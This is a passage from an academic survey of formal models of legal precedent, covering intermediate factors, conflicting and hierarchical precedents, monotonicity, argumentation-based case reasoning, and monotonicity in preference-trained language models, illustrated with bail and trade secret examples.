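In the reason-based version by the philosopher Ilaria Canavotto and Horty, a precedent for a step is the court's decision on that step together with its reason. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, they explain that the decision ranks this reason above the opposing one, and that later courts must respect the ranking at every level. If the judge in Precedent 7 relied on both the conviction and the second charge, the decision ranks {P, V} above {J} on reoffending. It also ranks {A} above {L} on release.

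Both approaches differ from flat constraint, which Roth and Verheij used in earlier work. Flat constraint uses the hierarchy only to work out which side each basic factor favours. For example, a job counts against reoffending, and reoffending counts against release, so a job favours release. Applying this method to the bail hierarchy gives back the original list of factors, so the court's intermediate findings have no effect on later cases.

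A hierarchy can also loosen the constraint. Suppose the judge in Precedent 1, who released the defendant in {T, J, P}, first found that the job made the defendant unlikely to reoffend despite the conviction, and then that the community ties were enough for release. Canavotto and Horty's flattening method keeps only {T} as the reason for release, so the flat reason model requires release in {T, P}. In their hierarchical model, a court can find that the defendant in {T, P}, who has no job, is likely to reoffend, and order detention.

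Canavotto and Horty call a fact like the job in this example an enabler, a term from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. An enabler allows another reason to take effect without itself being a reason for the outcome. They suggest adding enablers to the reason model so that the flat version no longer binds in such cases. Bench-Capon (2024), in *Intermediate factors and precedential constraint*, answers that an enabler is logically part of the reason, so the flat reason should have been {T, J}. Either correction lets a court detain the defendant in {T, P} without reinterpreting the precedent, provided the first judge reasoned in two steps.

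### Strong and weak findings

Bench-Capon's main objection is that basic factors may establish an intermediate factor strongly or weakly, and that the hierarchical models ignore the difference. Bench-Capon (2023), in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, illustrates this with two real trade secret disputes, in which the courts had to decide whether the plaintiff's information was valuable:

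| Case | Protection of the information | Availability to others | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* | security measures | others could reverse engineer it | plaintiff |
| *MBL v. Diekman* | security measures | competitors already knew it | defendant |

If "protected" and "available" are intermediate factors, both apply in both cases. Under *Mason*, protection then outweighs availability, so the court in *MBL* should have found for the plaintiff. But the two decisions are easy to reconcile, because reverse engineering takes time and money, whereas security measures are of little use once competitors know the secret. Bench-Capon concludes that judges ask whether the protection in a particular case was sufficient, rather than ranking protection and availability in general. He chose these intermediate factors to illustrate the problem, and an analyst could avoid it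 here by choosing narrower ones.

The bail example has the same weakness. In {A, P, V}, the defendant has a perfect attendance record, a conviction and a second charge, but no job. Precedent 7 forces release, because its judge held that perfect attendance outweighs a likelihood of reoffending. But the defendant in Precedent 7 had a job, and a judge could reasonably think that someone without one is more likely to reoffend and should stay in custody.

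Bench-Capon adapts another example from Canavotto and Horty. Two parents, Jo and Jack, want to be consistent about giving their children ice cream. Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and Jo lets him have some. Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher. If Jo's decision means that good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school, Jack must let Emma have ice cream too. Bench-Capon thinks Jack may refuse, because interrupting a teacher disturbs the whole class.

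Bench-Capon argues more generally that parents can safely rank home above school only if folding clothes and making a bed are equally good, and inattention and interrupting are equally bad. To know this, they would need decisions on all four combinations of one home factor and one school factor. Those decisions would already settle every such case, so the general ranking would add nothing. He therefore uses intermediate factors to explain decisions but not to constrain them.

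This argument shows that the ranking is uncertain until courts have tested it. Canavotto and Horty could answer that a court may follow a ranking before then, just as courts follow a stated reason that no one has yet applied to new facts. But following a ranking of intermediate factors requires more trust in the earlier judge than following a stated reason, because the ranking covers more situations.

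Bench-Capon also objects that intermediate factors are not part of the law. Analysts invented them to describe how judges reason, and judges might not recognise them, whereas issues appear in statutes and leading cases. Canavotto and Horty do not dispute this for trade secret law, but they are interested in reasoning about norms more generally. They also point out that rankings of basic factors are just as useless if courts disagree about which basic factors matter.

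### Grading the intermediate factors

*Hierarchical a Fortiori Reasoning with Dimensions* (2023) combines the hierarchy with dimensions, so that an intermediate conclusion can have a degree. Precedents set a lower and an upper limit on that degree instead of forcing a finding. In van Woerkom's example, a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offence received a risk score of 5 out of 10, and a 20-year-old man with four received an 8. A 25-year-old woman with two earlier offences must then score between 5 and 8.

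These limits on the woman's score also limit her bail. One defendant with a score of 2 had to pay $2,500 in bail, and another with a score of 9 had to pay $20,000. The woman's record of attending hearings and her risk of fleeing also lie between theirs, or match one of them, so her bail must be between the two amounts. A court can work this out without deciding her exact score. *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) presents this as one of four result models, which differ in whether they use a hierarchy and whether they use dimensions.

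Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, use the graded model to answer Bench-Capon. They first note that even the ungraded model does not bind Jack automatically. Max's case establishes that folding clothes counts as tidying the room, but not that making a bed does, so Jack is bound only if someone has already found that Emma tidied her room. They concede, however, that the ungraded model cannot directly express that interrupting a teacher is worse than inattention.

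They then argue that Bench-Capon treats the intermediate factors as dimensions. They give Max 2 for tidiness and for behaviour at home, and Emma 3 for both, since a made bed makes a room tidier than folded clothes do. They give Max 3 for behaviour at school, but his case does not force a score of at least 3 for Emma, because she interrupted her teacher and he did not. Jack may therefore refuse the ice cream. If Emma had only been inattentive, as Max was, her school score would have to be at least 3 and Jack would have to agree. Even then, flat constraint would let him refuse, because Emma did not fold her clothes.

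The bail example shows how much depends on the scores. Suppose judges score the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10:

| New case | Flat list | Likely to reoffend, yes or no | Precedent 7 scored 7, Precedent 2 scored 9 | Both scored 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {T, J, P, V} | open | detention | open | detention |
| {A, P, V} | open | release | open | release |

If the defendant in Precedent 2 scored higher because they had no job, the precedents together no longer constrain the decision. The defendant in {T, J, P, V} must score 7, like the one in Precedent 7, and detention at a score of 9 does not require detention at 7. The precedents together constrain the decision only if the judges' scale is too coarse for having a job to change the score.

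Fine-grained scores do not always remove the extra constraint. If a judge had detained a defendant in {T, P} with a score of 5, a court would have to detain the defendant in {T, J, P, V}, whose score is 7. On the flat list, the court could still order release by pointing to the job. In the scores, a second charge adds more to the risk than a job takes away. The result model with dimensions cannot make this kind of trade-off without a hierarchy.

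Prakken and van Woerkom have answered the objection that hierarchical models cannot tell strong findings from weak ones, at least for result models. Nobody has yet built a graded version of Canavotto and Horty's model. Their answer also requires someone to grade each finding on a scale that different courts share. Prakken and van Woerkom's model suits bail decisions well because risk scores already exist for them, but a judge who finds that information was "available" seldom says to what degree.

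Prakken and van Woerkom see a drawback in Bench-Capon and Atkinson's proposal to turn degrees into factors first, because cut-off points are often hard to find. They add that basic factors can also be strong or weak (a child may throw one toy or twenty), so the objection applies equally to the flat model that Bench-Capon prefers.

Prakken and van Woerkom say that whether intermediate findings bind courts in practice is a legal question beyond their expertise. They argue only that a court using such findings to justify its decisions should apply them consistently. Bench-Capon and Atkinson already accept part of this, because they recognise "ascription precedents", which constrain how courts move from facts to factors.

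Bench-Capon's own program for the ice cream example also comes close to the graded model. It grades tidiness and behaviour, with levels such as "good" and "excellent", and cites a precedent for each step. When Max folds his clothes but interrupts his teacher, the program refuses him ice cream and cites the decision against Emma. That decision weighed interrupting a teacher against making a bed, so it settles Max's case only if making a bed and folding clothes count as the same degree of tidiness.

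## Conflicting precedents, higher courts and later decisions

The reason model, as Horty first defined it, assumes a consistent case base, in which no court has departed from an outcome that earlier cases required. Real case bases contain conflicting decisions because judges overlook precedents, disagree with them and change their minds.

Precedent 1 released the defendant in {T, J, P} because of community ties. Suppose another judge later detains the defendant in {T, J, A, P} because of the conviction. Call this decision Precedent 8, written ({T, J, A, P}, {P}, detention). A third judge then has to decide a new case with the facts {T, J, P}. In the result model, Precedent 1 forces release, because the facts are the same. But Precedent 8 forces detention, because the new defendant has the same conviction and one factor fewer for release, so the judge cannot follow both.

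The reason model does worse because it allows a decision only if the case base is consistent afterwards. Precedent 1 ranks {P} below {T} and Precedent 8 ranks {T} below {P}, and no later decision can remove this inconsistency. Taken literally, the test therefore forbids every decision in every later case, even a case with neither a conviction nor community ties.

### Allowing no new conflicts

Horty suggested in 2011 that courts should only have to avoid adding contradictions to the ones they inherit. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, works out what follows from this. A conflict is a pair of reasons that the case base ranks both ways. If inc(Γ) is the set of conflicts in a case base Γ, a court may add a decision *c* when

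inc(Γ ∪ {*c*}) ⊆ inc(Γ),

that is, when every conflict in the enlarged case base was there before. For a consistent case base, this is the original reason model.

Applying the definition directly is slow, because CATO's factors alone give about 67 million pairs of opposing reasons to check. Canavotto proves that a court needs to look for only two kinds of precedent. Suppose the court wants to decide the facts *G* for side *s* because of reason *R*.

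- A defeater is a precedent won by the other side whose reason is present in *G* and whose facts include *R*.
- A supporter is a precedent won by *s* whose reason is part of *R* and whose facts include every factor against *s* in *G*.

The model forbids the decision exactly when it has a defeater and no supporter:

1. If there is a supporter, the case base already ranks *R* above everything that opposes *s* in *G*. The new decision adds no ranking, so it cannot add a conflict.
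2. If there is no supporter, the decision adds at least one new ranking, which puts *R* above all the opposing factors in *G* together. A defeater ranks them the other way, so the result is a new conflict.
3. If there is no defeater, nothing in the case base contradicts the decision.

With 60 past decisions for release and 40 for detention, testing a proposed release takes at most 160 comparisons. Each release decision could support the proposal and needs two comparisons, while each detention decision could defeat it and needs one.

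With Precedents 1 and 8 as the case base, the model gives these results:

| New case | Release | Detention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {T, P} | allowed, Precedent 1 is a supporter | allowed, Precedent 8 is a supporter | open |
| {T, P, V} | forbidden | allowed | detention forced |
| {J, P} | forbidden | allowed | detention forced |

In {T, P, V}, the second charge distinguishes the case from Precedent 1, which therefore cannot support release. Precedent 8 still supports detention.

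Canavotto also proves that a court always has at least one allowed decision and never has to decide for both sides. Her conditions imply that a court must decide for a side when at least one precedent, taken alone, forces that outcome and no precedent forces the opposite one. When precedents force opposite outcomes, the court may choose. Taken alone, Precedent 1 forces release in eight of the 32 situations and Precedent 8 forces detention in 16. Four situations fall in both groups, so the court may choose in those four, and release remains forced in four others and detention in 12.

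This is a sensible way to contain a contradiction, but it does not help a court identify which decision was mistaken. If Precedent 8 was wrong, it still forces detention in {J, A, P}, where courts could previously decide either way. Later decisions also never resolve the conflict. However many judges release a defendant in {T, P}, Precedent 8 still supports detention, and the next judge may detain an identical defendant.

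To help judges choose, Canavotto proposes counting a decision as better than a competing one if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. Suppose the case base also contains Precedent 3, which released the defendant in {T, A, P} because of community ties. Release in {T, P} for the reason {T} then has two supporters and one defeater, while detention for the reason {P} has one supporter and two defeaters, so release is better. Canavotto leaves some questions open, such as what to do when some reasons for release beat some reasons for detention and vice versa. The method also gives every precedent the same weight, so two hurried bail decisions would prevail over one considered supreme court ruling.

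### Ranking precedents by court and date

Lawyers who find conflicting precedents usually ask which courts decided them and when. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds this information to the formal models. Its example follows the civil courts of England and Wales, with the Supreme Court at the top, then the Court of Appeal, the High Court and about 170 county courts, whose decisions set no binding precedent. A decision binds a new case if it is relevant, came earlier and was made by a court with authority over the one hearing the new case. Relevance can be decided by the comparison used in the result model, although the definitions also work with other tests.

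Decisions can lose their force in two ways:

- A later court overrules a decision if it decides a case to which that decision is relevant the other way and has the power to do so. Higher courts have this power over lower ones. Some courts also have it over their own decisions in special circumstances. The UK Supreme Court, for example, sits in a larger panel than usual when it overrules itself.
- A decision is *per incuriam* ("through lack of care") if the court went against a binding precedent without the power to do so. The court that made the mistake may later ignore the decision, but lower courts must still follow it.

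If the remaining precedents conflict, the court follows the most recent decision of the highest court. The usual justification is that courts may change their approach as political, economic or social conditions change.

Suppose a bail judge must decide {T, J, P}, and that the appeal court has to follow its own decisions. The outcome depends on which courts made Precedents 1 and 8, and when:

| Precedent 1 (release) | Precedent 8 (detention) | Effect | Bail judge |
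|---|---|---|---|
| appeal court, 2010 | supreme court, 2015 | Precedent 8 overrules Precedent 1 | must detain |
| supreme court, 2010 | appeal court, 2015 | Precedent 8 is *per incuriam* | must release, following the higher court |
| appeal court, 2010 | appeal court, 2015 | Precedent 8 is *per incuriam* | must detain, following the later decision |
| appeal court, 2015 | appeal court, the same week | neither affects the other | may do either |

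When the appeal court made both decisions five years apart, the bail judge must follow Precedent 8, but the appeal court may ignore its own mistake and must then follow Precedent 1. The bail judge therefore has to order a detention that the appeal court has to reverse. This reflects English practice, in which only the court that made such a mistake, or a higher court, can correct it. In *Cassell v Broome*, the House of Lords held that the Court of Appeal could not disregard a House of Lords decision even if it was *per incuriam*.

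When the appeal court makes both decisions in the same week, neither date nor rank settles the conflict. Di Florio and colleagues treat such decisions as simultaneous, because neither set of judges could have read the other's reasons. They prove that if no decisions are simultaneous and relevance is defined as in the result model, any remaining conflict among the binding decisions of the highest court involves at least one *per incuriam* decision.

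Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, express these rules in a formal logic and add that a precedent binds again if the decision that overruled it was itself *per incuriam*. A court also makes no mistake when it goes against a precedent that another court has already overruled. A program may therefore have to trace a chain of other decisions to find the status of one. The chain always ends because the number of decided cases is finite.

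Their main example has six earlier decisions relevant to a new case before the High Court, four for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. County courts made two of them, one for each side, and these do not bind the High Court. The Supreme Court overruled its own earlier decision for the plaintiff by deciding a later case for the defendant. Another court then decided for the plaintiff although it had no power to depart from that ruling, so its decision was *per incuriam*. Of the two remaining decisions, the Supreme Court's decision for the defendant prevails over a lower court's decision for the plaintiff, although counting precedents would have favoured the plaintiff.

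The 2025 logic can also represent a court that is subordinate to two higher courts, neither of which ranks above the other. If their decisions conflict, the case stays open regardless of which decision came later.

### Stricter duties for lower courts

A court's rank may also affect how strictly its precedents bind. In *Vertical precedents in formal models of precedential constraint* (2019), Broughton argued that American courts may distinguish their own precedents but must follow a higher court's rule whenever it applies. This contradicts the view that courts at every level can distinguish precedents, a view that fits England better.

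Broughton's evidence comes mainly from what judges say about their duties. The US Supreme Court held in *Miranda v. Arizona* that prosecutors cannot use a suspect's answers to questioning in custody if the police had not read him his rights. In *New York v. Quarles*, the police asked a handcuffed man where in a supermarket he had hidden his gun. The Court let prosecutors use his answer by adding an exception for questions about immediate public safety. Lower courts may not narrow Supreme Court rulings in this way. In *Thurston Motor Lines v. Jordan K. Rand* (1983), an appeals court tried to narrow a Supreme Court ruling about unpaid freight charges by pointing to a difference in the facts. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that the appeals court had confused the facts of the earlier case with its holding.

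Judge Richard Posner had criticised the Supreme Court's ban on fixing resale prices since the early 1970s, but he applied it in a 1996 dispute about a petrol station. He wrote that it was "not cricket" to distinguish a precedent by a fact the earlier court had mentioned but given no weight, and he urged the Supreme Court to overrule the ban on fixing maximum prices. The Supreme Court did so the next year, but said that Posner's court had been right to follow the precedent.

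In the bail example, suppose that a supreme court made Precedent 1 and later Precedent 2, which detained the defendant in {T, P, V} because of the conviction and the second charge. A bail judge must now follow two rules:

- Release anyone with community ties, unless they have both a conviction and a second charge.
- Detain anyone with both a conviction and a second charge.

In {T, J, P, V}, the supreme court could still order release because of the steady job, but the bail judge must order detention. The two precedents settle 20 of the 32 situations for the bail judge, but only ten for the supreme court, which follows the reason model.

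A reviewer objected that this does not affect the reason model, because American judges forbid lower courts to *modify* higher courts' rules, whereas distinguishing a precedent in the reason model adds a ranking and leaves the earlier rule unchanged. Broughton replies that many judges say that lower courts must follow a rule that applies, without mentioning modification. He adds that Horty shows in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that the reason model is equivalent to one in which courts distinguish precedents by modifying their rules. So if the prohibition rules out distinguishing in one model, it does so in the other.

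The argument is convincing as an account of what American judges say they must do. Broughton thinks they generally comply but admits that Posner's case is only one example. He also assumes that the rule of each case is clear. If it is not, a lower court can choose a narrow reading, so how strictly a precedent binds depends partly on how carefully the higher court wrote its opinion.

Strict rules also create conflicts that the reason model avoids. Suppose a supreme court releases a defendant in {T, P} because of community ties (T) and detains one in {J, V} because of the second charge (V). The two decisions do not contradict each other, but under strict rules a defendant in {T, V} must be both released and detained. In the reason model, neither precedent forces an outcome in {T, V}.

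When precedents conflict, American courts follow the higher court's rule. If two rulings of the same supreme court conflict, lower courts generally follow the later one, on the assumption that the court used its power to limit or overrule the earlier one. Federal appeals courts usually follow the earlier of their own conflicting decisions, because they mostly sit in panels of three judges and a panel cannot overrule an earlier panel. Under the definitions of Di Florio and colleagues, the earlier ruling also prevails for a court that must follow its own decisions.

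### Records without courts

Officials and computer programs also produce records of past decisions, usually without a hierarchy of courts. Canavotto's model can handle such a record without changes, because it needs only the facts, outcomes and reasons. If a record lacks reasons, one can treat it as the result model does.

Rank helps resolve conflicts only if some people have authority over others' decisions, such as a supervisor who corrects an official. Dates matter if an office changes its policy or a developer replaces a program with a new version. But the order of decisions is irrelevant if one unchanged program makes them all without consulting earlier ones, or if officials never see each other's files. A decision also cannot be *per incuriam* if no earlier one was binding, so a contradiction does not show which decision was wrong.

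Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier that obeys the a fortiori rule for both sides could have made all the decisions in it. So if a program's decisions conflict, the program either breaks that rule or responds to something the record leaves out.

In a record of human decisions, conflict may instead come from disagreement between judges. Judges X and Y, who weighed the factors differently in the earlier example, would decide {T, P} in opposite ways, so their combined record is inconsistent even though each judge is consistent. Sorting the decisions by judge would remove this conflict, but not any conflict within one judge's decisions.

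## What monotonicity means in models of precedent

Reasoning is monotonic if adding information never overturns a conclusion. Classical logic is monotonic, since whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when another premise is added. Everyday reasoning is not, because people may withdraw a conclusion when they learn more. In a model of precedent, the meaning of "monotonic" depends on whether one adds a precedent, a fact about the new case or a factor that favours one side.

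### Precedents, information and favouring factors

In the result model, adding precedents never cancels a forced outcome. A case base forces an outcome if at least one of its precedents does, and that precedent remains when others are added. Van Woerkom proves the same for the versions with dimensions and with a hierarchy.

For example, Precedent 8, the detention in {T, J, A, P}, forces detention in {T, J, P}, but Precedent 1 still forces release there. A new precedent can also end a court's freedom to decide either way, as Precedent 2 did for {T, P, V}.

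Models that resolve conflicts between precedents are not monotonic. In Canavotto's model, an outcome binds only if no precedent forces the opposite one, so Precedent 8 frees later courts to detain the defendant in {T, J, P}. A decision can have this effect only by breaking her rule against creating new conflicts, because it must force detention where earlier cases forced only release. In the model of Di Florio and colleagues, a supreme court can lawfully cancel an obligation by overruling the precedent behind it.

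Adding information means learning more about a defendant whose record has gaps. Suppose the court knows that the defendant has community ties, a job and a conviction, and faces no second charge, but does not know whether the defendant attended earlier hearings. Precedent 1 forces release, and nothing the court learns about attendance can change that. Van Woerkom proves that, under his treatment of unknown facts, filling such gaps never changes a forced outcome.

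Monotonicity fails under the wording van Woerkom rejects, in which only a factor known to be present can distinguish the new case. Suppose the court does not know whether the defendant faces a second charge. That wording forces release, but the case becomes open if the prosecutor then proves the charge. Van Woerkom's version leaves the case open from the start.

There is still some case for the rejected wording, because a bail court often has to decide before all the facts have been checked. It may reasonably presume that a defendant faces no charges beyond those the prosecutor has mentioned. Evidence can rebut a presumption, so conclusions that rest on one cannot be monotonic in information.

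Comparing {T, J, P} with {T, J, P, V} is different from learning that a defendant faces a second charge. If every record is complete, the two sets describe two defendants, one without a second charge and one with it. Precedent 1 forces release for the first but not the second, and nobody has learned anything new about either.

A judge's decisions are monotonic in favouring factors if an extra factor for one side never turns a decision against that side. If such a judge releases the defendant in {T, J, P}, the judge must also release a second defendant, in {T, J, A, P}, who differs only in having a perfect attendance record. An extra factor can still help that side. Precedent 2 forces detention in {T, P, V}, but not if the defendant also has a job.

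The other two properties follow from the definition of a forced outcome, so they hold however judges decide. Monotonicity in favouring factors is a requirement on judges' decisions, and Precedents 1 and 8 together violate it. Whether the requirement is reasonable also depends on how the factors are listed. For example, the runner who stays at home in rain but goes out in warm rain violates it if heat counts as a reason to stay at home.

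### Forced outcomes and monotone decision rules

Monotonicity in favouring factors explains what a forced outcome is. A decision rule is any method that assigns release or detention to every fact situation. A rule is monotone if, whenever it decides a situation for one side, it also decides for that side in every situation at least as strong for that side. A rule fits a case base if it agrees with every precedent in the case base.

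In these terms, Liu and colleagues' result from the previous section is that a case base is consistent exactly when some monotone rule fits it. One direction has a short proof. Suppose a monotone rule fits the case base, and a precedent for release forces release in a situation where another precedent ordered detention. Since the rule is monotone and releases in the first precedent, it must also release in the second. But it must detain there to fit the case base. No rule can do both, so the case base has no such pair and is consistent.

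Conversely, given a consistent case base, we can define a rule that orders release wherever the case base forces release, and detention everywhere else.

1. The rule is monotone for release. If it releases in *G*, some precedent forces release there. Any situation at least as strong for release as *G* is also at least as strong as that precedent, so the rule releases there too.
2. The rule is monotone for detention. Suppose it detains in *G* and releases in *H*, although *H* is at least as strong for detention. Then *G* is at least as strong for release as *H*, and by step 1 the rule would release in *G*, which it does not.
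3. The rule fits the precedents for release, because each of them forces its own outcome.
4. The rule fits the precedents for detention. If it released in one of them, the case base would force release where a judge ordered detention, and it would be inconsistent.

The same rule shows that a consistent case base forces an outcome exactly when every monotone rule that fits the precedents gives that outcome:

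1. Suppose a precedent forces release in *G*. Every rule that fits the case base releases in that precedent, and if the rule is monotone it also releases in *G*.
2. Suppose no precedent forces release in *G*. The rule that grants only what is forced then detains in *G*. It is monotone and fits the precedents, so not every such rule gives release.
3. For detention, the argument uses the mirror-image rule, which detains only where the case base forces detention and releases everywhere else.

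Liu and colleagues add a third classifier output, undecided, for cases where the precedents force neither outcome, so one classifier works for both sides. Their proof also covers the reason model, because they make the same deletions as van Woerkom's translation does.

A forced outcome is therefore one that every monotone judge who accepts the precedents would reach, whatever weight they give to each factor. With five factors, there are 7,581 monotone rules, and 5,405 of them fit Precedents 1 and 2. All 5,405 release in the same four situations and detain in the same two. They disagree about the other 26, where the strictest rule always detains and the most lenient always releases.

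The size of this group also explains why the result model binds so little. The group includes rules that no sensible judge would use, and any one of them can leave a case undecided. Allowing only rules that add up weights would make precedents force more outcomes, as in the earlier example with detention in {T, P} and {J, V}.

The equivalence fails when a case base is inconsistent. No monotone rule fits such a case base, so it is trivially true that every fitting rule gives release and that every fitting rule gives detention, just as contradictory premises imply everything in classical logic. In the result model, however, two conflicting precedents force both outcomes only in situations to which both apply.

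At the other extreme, precedents may force an outcome in every possible situation. Van Woerkom calls such a case base complete, and one that is also consistent is itself a classifier. Two bail decisions can produce such a classifier. Suppose one judge releases a defendant who has only community ties, despite a conviction and a second charge, and another detains a defendant who has a job, perfect attendance and nothing against them, but no community ties. Together, they force release for everyone with community ties and detention for everyone without them.

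This may be impossible with dimensions. Van Woerkom's example rates the risk of reoffending by age and number of earlier convictions, where older people count as a lower risk. In any finite record, no precedent can force either rating for someone who is one year older than the oldest person rated high-risk and has one more conviction than anyone rated low-risk.

### Precedents as exceptions to a default

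Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) gives up monotonicity in precedents in exchange for an answer in every case. Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni introduced it in 2016. It uses Phan Minh Dung's theory of argumentation, which represents a debate as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. One accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument whose attackers are each attacked by an accepted argument, and repeats the second step until no more arguments can be accepted.

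In AA-CBR the arguments are the past cases, the new case and a default outcome, which has no features. The attacks follow three rules:

- A past case attacks a less specific case, or the default, if the outcomes differ. "Less specific" means that it has only some of the first case's features.
- It does not do so if a third case with the same outcome as the attacker lies between the two.
- The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes that case as irrelevant.

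The new case gets the default outcome if the default ends up among the accepted arguments, and the opposite outcome otherwise.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, illustrate this with a simplified criminal law. The default is "not guilty", and one past defendant who committed homicide was found guilty. The new defendant committed homicide in self-defence. The past case attacks the default and nothing attacks the past case, so the answer is "guilty".

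Suppose the court acquits this defendant anyway, and the acquittal becomes the second past case on record. When the next defendant kills in self-defence, the acquittal attacks the homicide case, which can no longer defeat the default. The new precedent has therefore changed the answer from "guilty" to "not guilty".

A presumption of innocence should work this way, much as courts add exceptions to general rulings. The result model allows the same outcome without a reversal. If self-defence is a factor for acquittal, the homicide case never forced a conviction in the new case, and the court was free to decide either way. AA-CBR has to predict an outcome before any court has considered self-defence, so it must be able to withdraw that prediction.

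A deeper difference is that AA-CBR ignores the direction of factors, as Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*. They give the example of two past credit card applications. The bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and insufficient income but also a long and stable employment history.

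Consider an applicant with a limited credit history, stable employment and sufficient income. The result model forces approval, because the bank approved someone with the same strength and one more weakness. AA-CBR rejects the application whichever outcome is the default. The new applicant lacks the feature "insufficient income", so AA-CBR treats the approved case as irrelevant and the rejection stands. The sufficient income therefore causes the rejection, which violates monotonicity in favouring factors.

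Ignoring direction also has an advantage. A runner might run by default, stay at home on wet days and on hot days, but run on days that are both hot and wet. AA-CBR treats the hot, wet day as an exception to the other two, so nobody has to invent a factor for the combination. But it would treat a careless decision as an exception in the same way.

Paulino-Passos and Toni accept that new precedents may reverse answers, but think that some reversals are wrong. If the system already gives a certain answer in a case and a court then decides the case that way, the decision should not change any other answer. Logicians call this cautious monotonicity, and Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that AA-CBR lacks it. The following invented record shows how it can fail:

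| Past case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| homicide | guilty |
| homicide, self-defence | not guilty |
| taking goods | guilty |
| taking goods, owner's consent | not guilty |

A defendant who killed in self-defence and took goods without consent is guilty because of the taking. A second defendant, who killed in self-defence and took goods with consent, is not guilty. If a court convicts the first defendant, as expected, the conviction joins the record. It then attacks the earlier acquittal for self-defence, because it is more specific and has the opposite outcome. The original homicide case defeats the default again, and the second defendant becomes guilty.

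The result model does not have this problem, because adding a decision that the case base already forces changes nothing. Paulino-Passos and Toni fix AA-CBR with a variant that amounts to using only the cases they call "surprising" and "sufficient". In the example, the conviction for taking goods is not surprising, so the variant would leave it out. They also prove that, for a classifier that gives an outcome for every input, cautious monotonicity means that adding its own predictions to its training data does not change its predictions.

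Their variant also handles contradictory records better. Suppose two past defendants have the single feature "homicide" and only one was guilty. In ordinary AA-CBR the two cases attack each other, so neither is accepted. The default, a presumption of innocence, is not accepted either, because the guilty case attacks it. The answer is therefore "guilty", although no accepted case supports it.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, tested AA-CBR on records of 6,172 American defendants, using features that they extracted from decision trees. AA-CBR predicted whether defendants would reoffend with about 66 per cent accuracy, against 67 per cent for the decision trees, and its models had 91 per cent fewer nodes than the trees. These results do not show whether AA-CBR treats stronger cases at least as well as weaker ones.

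### One more judgement in favour of an option

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model to match their choices. Each comparison resembles a small precedent, and one would expect a judgement in favour of a reply to help that reply. Two papers from 2025 show that whether it does depends on what one measures.

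Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six versions of Meta's Llama models on comparisons between replies and recorded each reply's score before and after every training step. The score of the chosen reply sometimes fell, and the score of the rejected one sometimes rose.

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, explain the effect with a program that only multiplies features by weights. To put their example into words, suppose that it scores replies by how many warnings and how many examples they contain. Reply *a* has one warning, *b* has two, and *c* has one example and no warnings. The weights are 1 for a warning and 0.9 for an example. A user then prefers *a* to *b*, and training lowers the weight of a warning to 0.8:

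| Reply | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, one warning | 1 | 0.8 |
| *b*, two warnings | 2 | 1.6 |
| *c*, one example | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Reply *a* now trails *b* by 0.8 points instead of 1. But its own score has fallen, and it now ranks below *c*, although nobody compared the two. Ranking *c* above *a* may be correct, since someone who prefers one warning to two may prefer none at all. However, a user who wanted exactly one warning would have done better not to report a preference, and Fageot and colleagues worry that people will start to misreport their preferences.

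Bareilles and colleagues prove that the gain on the rejected reply is no accident. Let *g* be the gradient of *a*'s lead over *b*, that is, how the lead responds to small changes in the model's parameters. Let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at its minimum. If developers add the comparison with a small weight ε, the lead changes by approximately

ε · *k* · *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*,

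where *k* is positive because the loss rewards a larger lead. At a strict minimum with positive definite *H*, the product *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g* is positive whenever *g* is not zero, so the lead grows. For the score of *a* alone, the first *g* becomes the gradient of that score. The two gradients can then point in opposing directions, and the result can be negative, as it was for the reply with one warning.

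The table compares a language model trained by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, with the much older Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option its own score.

| After a judgement for *a* over *b* | Bradley–Terry | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| *a*'s lead over *b* does not shrink | always | for a comparison of small weight, near a strict minimum |
| *a*'s score does not fall | always | not guaranteed |
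| *a*'s probability does not fall | always | not guaranteed |

The guarantee for DPO covers only the two replies compared, so a comparison that strengthens *a* against *b* can still reverse the order of *a* and *c*. The guarantee also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which developers may not achieve. If the scores are linear in the parameters and the loss is suitably convex, the guarantee for *a*'s lead over *b* extends to comparisons of any weight.

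Bradley–Terry is safer because a judgement about one option cannot change the features of another, but for the same reason it learns nothing about options that nobody has compared. Fageot and colleagues found a class of linear models that avoids both problems. For example, a video's score can be the sum of a score for its channel and a score specific to the video. A judgement in favour of one video then also raises the scores of the other videos on the channel, and it never lowers the favoured video's own score. In tests on synthetic data, such models were more accurate than Bradley–Terry, especially when there were few comparisons.

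Language models are unlikely to have this stronger property. The condition Bareilles and colleagues give for it compares each possible reply with every other, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with reply length.

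## Whether following precedent in this way is fair

In Precedent 1, a judge released the defendant in {T, J, P}. In Precedent 8, another judge detained the defendant in {T, J, A, P}, who also had a perfect attendance record. The second defendant can complain that someone with a weaker case went home. Behind the complaint is an argument from fairness:

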